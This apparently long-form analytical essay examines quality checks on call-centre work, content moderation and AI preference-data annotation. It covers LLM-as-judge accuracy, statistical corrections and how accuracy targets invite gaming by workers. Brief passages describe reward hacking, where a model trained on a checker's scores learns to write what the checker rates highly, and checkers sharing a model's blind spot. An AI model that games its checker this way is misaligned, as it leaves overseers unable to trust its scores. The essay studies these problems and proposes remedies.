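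But a tool can apply the wrong standard consistently. In a paper on its standards committee's work, COPC (2024) called for regular calibration of automated scoring against a set standard. Release 7.1 of the COPC standard, the last before Release 8.0, then formally included software in quality assurance and added a metric called "learning accuracy". COPC's summary describes this as the reliability of a machine-learning model, taking into account factors such as precision and recall (the catch rate). A centre needs both, because software can have high precision and still miss most bad calls. The summary gives no minimum for either.

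Scoring every call helps most with rare problems. If one call in 5,000 contains a privacy breach, a random sample of 1,000 calls will include none about 82% of the time, while scoring 100,000 calls would give the software about 20 to find. Common problems don't need full coverage. McNair and Webber describe a client that left 40% of customers' issues unresolved. A rule that customers had to submit a written request accounted for 14 of those 40 percentage points. (Their article also puts the unresolved share at 60%, but the breakdown only adds up with 40%.) A random sample of 1,000 calls would have measured the rule's share to within about 2 percentage points.

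### How well automated scores match people's

Scorebuddy's *AI Call Center Quality Assurance* advertises scoring accuracy above 95%. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that largely automated checking could be more than 90% accurate, compared with 70% to 80% for manual scoring, but doesn't explain what standard it used to judge either. Both firms have something to sell. The accuracy figures would also mean little without a catch rate, because when few calls are bad, software can score well by passing every call.

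There are few independent tests on customer calls, and the closest phone-call test comes from medicine. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, a specially trained model and four hospital staff judged from patient interviews whether any of five clinical outcomes had occurred. The model was right 92.3% of the time and the staff 83.4%. The model had a higher catch rate (97.5% against 85.5%) and a lower false alarm rate (6.9% against 13%). The staff were trainee radiologists who had each done only about 30 such interviews, so experienced auditors might have done better. Whether a patient reported an event is also mostly a question of fact, closer to "did the call handler check the caller's identity?" than to "was the call handler helpful?"

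Models do worse on the second kind of question. For *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out service tasks in conversation, one researcher reviewed 2,880 verdicts that a language model had given on 100 dialogues. The researcher agreed with 94.0% of them overall, but with only 81.6% of those on whether an unrequested suggestion was beneficial.

A person who sees the model's verdict first may be inclined to accept it, which would make such figures too high. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* reports that auditors of mental health services worked modestly faster with AI support, but that their scoring also changed, in ways that differed between auditors. Hiding the model's scores, as the *ES-Trace* team did, is safer. *ES-Trace* reports that two people who independently scored 80 items gave the same score 79% of the time, while the model matched a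 person 69% of the time. The gap in weighted kappa was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ran from 0.19 below human agreement to 0.02 above it, so the model could be considerably worse than a second person.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people's scores with those of two OpenAI models on 242 retail and telecoms conversations held by AI voice agents. The researchers work for Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. People and models gave similar average scores for how efficiently the conversation moved, but the models rated the user's experience about twice as highly as people did. The largest gap was on the safety of irreversible actions. In one telecoms test, people's scores averaged 0.98 and GPT-4.1's averaged about 0.18. The researchers take this as a sign that people judge safety more strictly, but if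 a high score means a safe conversation, as the metric's name suggests, people were far more lenient. Similar averages are also weak evidence of agreement, because two scorers can fail the same number of calls without failing the same ones.

In another vendor's study, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested whether automated verdicts depend on things that shouldn't matter. They gave 18 models 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts and changed details such as the call handler's name, or added information about past performance, while keeping the substance of the call the same. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts flipped, depending on the model. If the right verdict is the same for both versions, one verdict in each flipped pair must be wrong, so a flip rate of 13% implies an average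 error rate of at least 6.5%. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Centres can more easily remove names and past scores from what the software reads, though accents and turns of phrase will remain.

### Models that audit annotators

Annotation vendors have also begun to combine automated and human checks. Toloka presented its version at NeurIPS, in *Scaling Data Quality in the Era of LLMs*. *PrivacyAlign*, the dataset about leaks by AI agents, describes such a process in much more detail, and models took part in nearly every step.

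Tamber and colleagues used three language models to write the scenarios, produce the messages and other actions that annotators would compare, and choose which pairs to show them. Annotators saw a pair only if all three models judged both actions sensible and agreed that at least one leaked sensitive information, and at least two models agreed on which action was better.

Annotators then gave their labels, preference and explanation. The software required explanations of a minimum length and warned annotators about contradictions. After they submitted their answers, it showed them an AI-written list of the information in each action, without judgements about privacy, and let them revise. In this order, annotators can use the list to catch details they overlooked, but it can't influence their first answers. A team that copies this process should still calculate agreement from the first answers,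 because all the annotators read the same list before revising.

In the audit described earlier, another language model then scored how specific each explanation was. The researchers also reviewed every label marked "unsure" and removed clearly rushed work. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people, or about six each. With so few items per person, human review of flagged annotators is essential, because if the model wrongly flagged 10% of good explanations, about one careful annotator in nine would get at least two flags in six items.

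An annotator's explanation can be specific and still support the answer they didn't choose. A team could test for this by giving a model the two answers and the explanation, hiding the annotator's choice, and asking which answer the explanation supports. A mismatch between the model's answer and the annotator's choice would suggest a slip or careless work. The test would miss annotators who argue coherently for a bad choice, and those who copy both the choice and the explanation from a chatbot.

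The human labels in *PrivacyAlign* are weakest on omissions. Annotators agreed 75.8% of the time about whether an action left out something the task needed, but kappa was only 0.12. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to how rarely annotators marked an omission (16.5% of responses). But their figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, another did so only about 27% of the time, so they barely agreed on which responses had the problem. Annotators saw the two actions but not the long record of emails and files behind them. A model that reads the whole record could help by finding information missing from both actions.

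### What flagged items leave out

Requiring three models to agree makes it likely that the pairs shown to annotators contain real leaks, but it also favours obvious ones. Suppose each model independently recognises 90% of leaked medical details and 30% of leaked salaries. All three will recognise 73% of the medical leaks but under 3% of the salary leaks. The annotators can't correct this, because they never see the excluded pairs.

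Teams create a similar gap when they compare a model's labels with an annotator's and send only the disagreements to an expert. Suppose the annotator and the model each mislabel 100 of 1,000 items, with two possible labels, and 60 of the mistakes are on the same items. They disagree on 80 items, which the expert corrects, but the other 60 errors remain among the 920 items on which they agree. If the mistakes had been independent, only about 10 would have remained. The expert could discover the problem by checking a random sample of 200 of the 920 items, which would contain about 13 errors.

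A model's errors can also bias individual scores. Scoring all of Miguel's 1,500 weekly decisions would have removed most of the luck involved in a sample of 55. But suppose software that checks calls catches every real error and also wrongly fails 1% of most people's good calls. For call handlers with a strong accent, whose transcripts contain more mistakes, it wrongly fails 4%. Two people who both handle 97% of calls correctly would score about 96% and 93%. With a target of 95%, one would pass and the other fail almost every month, and scoring more calls would only make the difference look more certain. Having people check a sample from the whole site would correct the site's average but not these two scores. To correct those, the centre has to sample enough calls from each group to see whether the software's error rates differ between groups.

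### Combining the model's scores with a human sample

People can check a random sample to estimate how far the model's average is off, and the team can then correct the average for all items. This is prediction-powered inference, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) credits to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues. For N items in total and a random sample of n:

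estimate = (1/N) Σ_all f_i + (1/n) Σ_sample (h_j − f_j)

Here f is the model's verdict and h is the human's, each 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The first term is the model's average verdict over all the work, and the second is the average difference between the human's and the model's verdicts on the sample.

Suppose the model flags errors in 3% of 100,000 labels. In a random sample of 500, people find errors in 5% and the model flags about 2.5%. The estimated error rate for all the labels is 3% + (5% − 2.5%) = 5.5%. This is higher than the 5% people found because the model flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly cleaner than average.

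The gain in precision depends on how often human and model disagree about particular items. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for yes-or-no verdicts, which can be written as:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − Δ²)/n

In this formula, p is the error rate the model reports, d is the share of items on which human and model disagree, and Δ is the difference between their average error rates. With 100,000 labels, the first term is negligible. Without the model, human checks of the same 500 items would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The table shows the margin with the model's help, depending on how many of the model's flags people confirm in the sample.

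| Model's flags that people confirm | Items on which they disagree | Margin of error | Human checks needed for the same margin without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 1.4 points | about 970 |
| Three-quarters | 3.75% | 1.7 points | about 640 |
| Half | 5% | 1.9 points | about 480 |
| None | 7.5% | 2.4 points | about 320 |

When errors are rare, the method narrows the uncertainty only if people confirm more than about half of the model's flags. With a worse model, the team would do better to ignore its scores and use the human sample alone. A refinement called PPI++ weights the model's contribution, so the team doesn't have to choose between using it fully and ignoring it. When errors are rare and the set of items is large, the best weight is close to the share of flags that people confirm. The method also gains little if the model has scored few items beyond the sample, because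 the first term of the variance is then no longer small.

In the table's first row, the human and the model agree on 97.5% of items, yet the model finds only half the errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a common practice in which researchers report high agreement on a small human-labelled sample and then analyse the model's scores as if they were human. The first row is a good reason to distrust this practice. The paper provides corrected versions of nine standard statistical tests, so researchers can still use familiar methods to, for example, compare two systems.

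Unlike the earlier correction for auditors' errors, this estimator doesn't require the model's catch rate, which is hard to measure with a random sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so if the model misses one, the measured catch rate changes by 50 percentage points. A team that needs the catch rate should sample more heavily from items likely to be defective and reweight the results.

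The estimator corrects the model towards the people in the sample, who also make mistakes. If a person and the model both miss an error, h − f is zero and the estimate stays too low. People can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared labels that people and language models had given to educators' messages, without knowing who had produced them. The expert preferred the human labels 51.5% of the time. For several of the 72 categories, the human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred a model's reading. The expert can be wrong too, but a team shouldn't assume that the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a person. In the example above, a third person could settle all the disagreements by examining about 13 to 38 items. To measure errors that everybody misses, the team still has to plant known errors.

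### When the checker resembles the model in training

COPC's standards committee asked, "What happens when AI is supposed to assess itself?" The question matters even more for preference data, because the checked labels help train the next model. If the checker has the same blind spot as the model being trained, it may remove the labels that could have corrected that model.

Suppose 100 messages leak someone's salary. Annotators recognise 80 of the leaks, while the checker recognises only 10%, both of those 80 and of the 20 that annotators missed. If the team keeps only the labels on which the two agree, 8 correct labels and 18 wrong ones remain. Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 31%, even though annotators and the checker agree on every remaining label. A model trained on these labels would learn that salaries are usually fine to share, and the same checker would then approve its messages.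 *UniSRM*, which discarded labels that conflicted with Gemini's, took this kind of risk.

A second model's approval is worth less than a second independent opinion, because models tend to agree with each other. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared how people and three language models scored academic writing by graduate students. In almost all cases, the models agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. *ATOD* reports that replacing its checker with a model from another family changed scores by 1.0 to 3.4 points, so its results don't depend heavily on one model. But two models with the same blind spot would also have given similar scores.

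Giving the checker human judgements to work from is more promising. Tamber and colleagues showed their scoring model what annotators had written about two earlier responses to the same prompt, including what they thought had leaked and why. This made its judgements more reliable, and small models trained with its scores came closer to people's views on privacy. This method can help only on prompts that people have already annotated, and models chose those prompts in *PrivacyAlign*.

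A developer should therefore draw its random sample for human review before any model filters the data, so that the sample includes labels the checker later discards. It should draw a new sample whenever it changes the checker or substantially retrains the model that writes the answers. A correction estimated on the old model's answers may be wrong for the new model's, especially if training has made the new model more likely to write answers that the checker rates highly.

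## Accuracy targets, pay and gaming

A model trained on a checker's scores learns to write whatever the checker rates highly. Workers similarly learn to produce what an auditor approves when the auditor's verdicts decide their pay or whether they keep their job. A rising score may then mean only that workers have become better at predicting those verdicts.

### Getting the point back

The best-documented case is Cognizant's site in Phoenix, where moderators risked their jobs if their accuracy fell below 95% in Facebook's audits. Newton compares the job to a video game in which players start with 100 points and fight to keep them. Moderators called a successful appeal against an error "getting the point back". In the short term, the auditor decided what counted as an error, so it made sense to appeal every time. Cognizant later required an in-house policy expert, who earned $1 an hour more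 than the moderators, to approve each appeal before the auditor saw it.

The rules banned moderators from lobbying auditors in person, but two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, said that moderators tried to intimidate him in the car park five or six times in a year. He began bringing a gun to work. Threats like these give auditors a reason to pass the next doubtful decision, even if they never reverse a verdict under threat. Moderators close to dismissal could appeal to Facebook, but Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook had worked through its backlog of appeals.

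Every moderator Newton asked said managers also discouraged them from taking questions about the rules to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client, so the site made up rules of its own. Facebook's standards didn't explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, and according to three former moderators, a team leader decided that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. During breaking news, managers posted conflicting instructions in an internal feed that showed posts out of order. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes after following an outdated post, and one complained that the confusion hurt the team's scores.

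Other vendors had similar problems. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern business school, concludes that disputes with auditors took up moderators' time and attention and made their workplaces more rancorous. Barrett interviewed two men who had moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for the vendor CPL, which let both go for allegedly missing its accuracy standards. One of them, Christopher Gray, recalled daily plans that worked out at 600 to 800 posts a shift. Facebook said that its vendors don't enforce quotas and that they encourage moderators to take as long as they need, but a daily plan can have the same effect as a quota. Miguel, in Phoenix, had no quota either, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

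Much of this testimony comes from people who had left, so it isn't a fair sample, and Gray was suing Facebook and CPL over psychological harm. The five moderators who told Newton in Phoenix that they felt safe and supported aren't a fair sample either, because they had volunteered to talk and the man who ran the site was sitting beside them.

Facebook gave its own account in *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, a February 2019 post by Osofsky, its vice-president of global operations. Its contracts required vendors to provide good facilities, breaks and psychological support. Facebook staff visited the sites, talked to moderators individually and in focus groups, and reviewed each vendor's performance monthly and quarterly. The company was also planning regular audits, and moderators could report concerns anonymously through its whistleblower hotline.

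Most of these safeguards concern how vendors treat their staff. A hotline suits a complaint about threats in the car park, but a moderator unsure about a choking image needs an answer within minutes. Osofsky promised to communicate policy updates more smoothly, which would help with the outdated posts. He doesn't mention appeals against audit verdicts or managers who discourage questions in his post.

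### What a pass mark rewards

With 55 audited decisions and a 95% target, luck determines many individual results. But moderators may be able to choose which items they judge. If a tenth of posts are hard, and a moderator agrees with the auditor on 98% of the easy posts and 60% of the hard ones, avoiding hard posts has the following effect.

| Hard posts the moderator avoids | Expected score | Chance of reaching 95% in a week |
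|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 37% |
| Half | 96% | 62% |
| All | 98% | 90% |

The moderator is no more skilled in the last row than in the first. The moderator's colleagues get the hard posts, and their scores fall. A manager who ranks the team by accuracy would promote the person who avoids the hard posts.

When moderators can't avoid a post, they score best by predicting the auditor's decision. Suppose a moderator thinks a certain kind of post breaks the rules but has noticed that auditors leave four in five of them up. Leaving such a post up earns the point 80% of the time, while removing it earns the point only 20% of the time. If everyone leaves these posts up, the client never sees the disagreement that would have shown the rule was unclear. The choking rule could escape notice in the same way if the site's auditors followed it too, unless Facebook's own staff happened to recheck one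 of those posts.

For preference labels, an agreement target can destroy the information that the developer is paying for. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two answers. Two honest annotators will agree 52% of the time, and the reward model will learn a gap of 0.4 points between the answers' scores. If the vendor pays for agreement, annotators who prefer the shorter answer have a reason to choose the longer one. Once 95% of annotators choose it, agreement rises to about 90% and the learned gap to 2.9 points. The vendor can report a great improvement in reliability, although the labels no longer show that 40% of people prefer the shorter answer.

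Appeals distort scores as well, because workers only appeal against verdicts that hurt them. Suppose the auditor from an earlier example, who catches 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of right ones, checks a moderator who is truly 94% accurate. The moderator will score 93.3% on average. If appeals reverse all the false flags and only those, the average rises to 95.2%, which is higher than the true figure because nobody appeals against an error that the auditor missed. If appeals also reverse a quarter of the justified flags, the average reaches 96.4%. A fair appeals process therefore needs someone to recheck a random sample of the decisions that auditors passed, at least when the client wants to know the true accuracy.

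The vendor also has reasons to want lenient audits. In Phoenix, the auditors who first judged the moderators' decisions worked for Cognizant, which had to meet Facebook's target. Suppose a vendor's monthly audit covers 10,000 decisions and gives a score of 94.6%. Changing 40 verdicts would raise the score to 95%, and if the contract offers a $100,000 bonus for reaching that target, each changed verdict is worth $2,500. Managers can ask auditors to give moderators the benefit of the doubt, so nobody has to falsify anything. Rechecks by the client, like Facebook's, offer some protection, but a client that rechecks a random 500 of the 10,000 decisions should expect to see only two of the 40. If the auditors changed the verdicts on appeal, the client would find many more by rechecking reversed verdicts.

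### The same pressures on annotators

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, describes similar pressures in AI data work. The two organisations surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Most respondents worked for vendors, most commonly Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Recruitment was through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, so the percentages may be too high for data workers in general.

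Only 14% of respondents said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. About 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limit, and 33% did so every week. Passing a task to someone with more time can be the right decision, but if everyone has the same limit, the longest tasks may end up with the people most willing to rush.

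A Telus rater gave the example of having five minutes to check a video for violations when the video might last three hours. A rater who took ten minutes would still be paid for only five. At the $14 an hour that some Telus workers reported earning, that rater would effectively earn $7 an hour.

According to the report's summary, 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This figure includes people who said it happened about once a month, while 46% said it happened several times a week or more. A GlobalLogic worker described having to reach 97% accuracy after almost no training, with guidelines that didn't cover the range of AI responses the raters had to judge.

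Appeals seemed to work no better than in Phoenix. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their answers. Managers often told workers to raise their average by doing more good work instead of appealing. That may be sensible advice for one worker, but the reviewer can still make the same mistake with the next expert. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker, who suspected that automated flagging had caused their suspension, returned after three months only because a manager stepped in.

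AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't measure errors in the labels, so the survey can't show how many bad labels these conditions cause. One fact checker guessed that 75% of poor or unusable work resulted from poor instructions. A developer could test that guess by taking a few hundred errors from an audit and having someone outside the vendor record whether the guidelines had given a clear answer. If the guidelines were unclear in most cases, a stricter accuracy target would punish annotators for the client's omissions.

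Higher pay doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, but describes even these workers as expendable. A lawyer who earns $150 an hour for 20 hours a week could lose $3,000 a week by contradicting a reviewer. Workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform told Eastern Eye that tasks could disappear without notice.

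Vendors pass some of the pressure they face on to their staff. According to Tech Policy Press, the Dutch research centre SOMO counted at least 30 intermediaries that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use for data work. One rater in the US survey recalled a manager warning staff to get their times down because the company hadn't yet won the project. A vendor in that position has little reason to tell the client that its time limits are too short.

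### Borrowed accounts and borrowed answers

Some workers and middlemen cheat. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as buyers and sellers of annotation accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. People in low-wage countries wanted accounts registered in Europe or North America, which pay more. Some offered to do the work and split the earnings with the account's owner, using internet connections that made them appear to be in the right country. One man claimed to set up ten false accounts a day, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and one took $100 from the reporters without handing over an account, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

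Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was doing the work.

Labels from a borrowed account aren't necessarily bad. One worker in Kenya said he kept his access by submitting good work. But if a client wants to know what Canadians prefer, careful answers from Nairobi are still the wrong data. Borrowed accounts also undermine checks that assume one person per account. Suppose annotators are wrong on 16% of items, and the same person provides two of the three labels on each. That person decides every majority vote, so the final error rate stays at 16% instead of falling to 7%. Agreement between pairs of labels rises from 73% to 82%, which makes the data look better.

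In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise research abstracts. A follow-up study that year put the figure at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using one. Asking them not to use a model and disabling copy and paste cut that rate by about half. Neither figure is a good estimate for preference work in 2026, because models have improved a lot since then and picking the better of two answers involves no writing. The written reasons that many projects require are closer to the task in those studies. If an annotator takes both the choice and the reason from a chatbot, the developer is paying human wages for the output of another company's model.

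Leaked test items are a separate problem. If annotators share the answers to half of a project's known-answer items, someone who is 80% accurate will score 90%. Comparing scores on old and new test items of similar difficulty can reveal leaks. In this example, the annotator would get about 90% of the old items right and 80% of the new ones. A gap that size could be chance for one person with 50 items of each kind, but not for a team with thousands of each.

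### Watching the screen

Platforms monitor their workers to try to prevent fraud, and this monitoring has also drawn complaints. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The group's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through invasive biometric checks before they can earn money. It puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000.

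Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. The complaints are allegations, and noyb gave no date for a decision by regulators when it announced them.

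*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's own notice about screen monitoring. On monitored projects, the software can take a screenshot about once a minute. Workers can refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

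This system takes about 1,200 screenshots a week of someone who works 20 hours. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent screenshot in 10,000, then each week about 11% of honest workers who work those hours would receive at least one false flag. A person should therefore examine the evidence before the platform withholds any money. Screenshots can also miss a worker who consults a chatbot on a phone, so they are better evidence of time spent on a task than of whose judgement went into it.

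### Weakening the link between score and pay

The simplest remedy is to make less depend on one score. Economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, so fixed pay may work better. A vendor could pay a fixed wage, judge workers on at least four weeks of combined audits, and make any bonus shrink gradually with each error. A gradual bonus would remove the sharp difference between two errors and three under Facebook's rule, but workers would still gain by avoiding hard items unless the vendor assigned work at random or adjusted scores for difficulty. Theory and arithmetic support this remedy, but none of the studies described here tested it on moderators or annotators.

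The evidence for making auditors independent is stronger, though it comes from another field. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment tested the three changes together, so random assignment alone might not achieve as much. A client could copy all three by choosing the auditors, paying them directly and rechecking their work. Barrett's proposal that social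 media companies employ their moderators themselves would also end the vendor's conflict of interest, but an in-house manager with a 95% target could still press auditors to be lenient.

Protected appeals would have helped Randy as well as the moderators he audited. The platform can hide the auditor's name, send the appeal to someone else and postpone dismissal until that person has decided. The accounts from Phoenix and Outlier are good evidence that weak appeals processes cause trouble, but they don't show how much a better process would improve accuracy. The client should at least count the reversals under each rule. If a third of reversals involve one paragraph of the guidelines, rewriting that paragraph will probably do more good than retraining the people who misread it.

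Giving workers a direct line to the client for questions is cheap. Workers describe the harm done without one, but nobody in these sources measured the benefit. The line should be separate from the whistleblower hotline and should hide the questioner's name from the vendor. Answers should be quick and go to every site at once. SOMO cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions, and few people will ask awkward questions if they expect to lose theirs.

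Credit for marking an item unclear has been through a direct test. In *Double or Nothing* (2015), Shah and Zhou designed a bonus that makes it worthwhile to answer only when reasonably sure. The bonus starts at a small amount. Each correct answer to a known-answer item multiplies it by 1/T, a skipped item leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. For someone who is right with probability c, answering multiplies the expected bonus by:

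c × (1/T)

Answering therefore raises a worker's expected pay only if c is greater than T. If T is two-thirds, a worker who is 80% sure gains 20% on average by answering, and one who is 60% sure loses 10%. In preliminary experiments with several hundred workers, this scheme reduced error rates at the same or lower cost. Losing everything for one mistake is harsh, so the scheme is better suited to a small bonus on top of a proper wage. It also needs items with right answers, so it can't reward annotators for honestly reporting that they have no clear preference. They need an option to say so that doesn't lower their score.

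Google appears to have moved in the opposite direction. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it used to encourage raters to skip specialised AI answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. That probably gets more items rated, but the client loses the useful warning that comes from raters marking items unclear. If 30 of 40 raters mark the same item unclear, the client should look at the item or the rule. If raters each receive a random share of the same work and one marks ten times as many items unclear as the others, that person probably needs training or is avoiding hard items.
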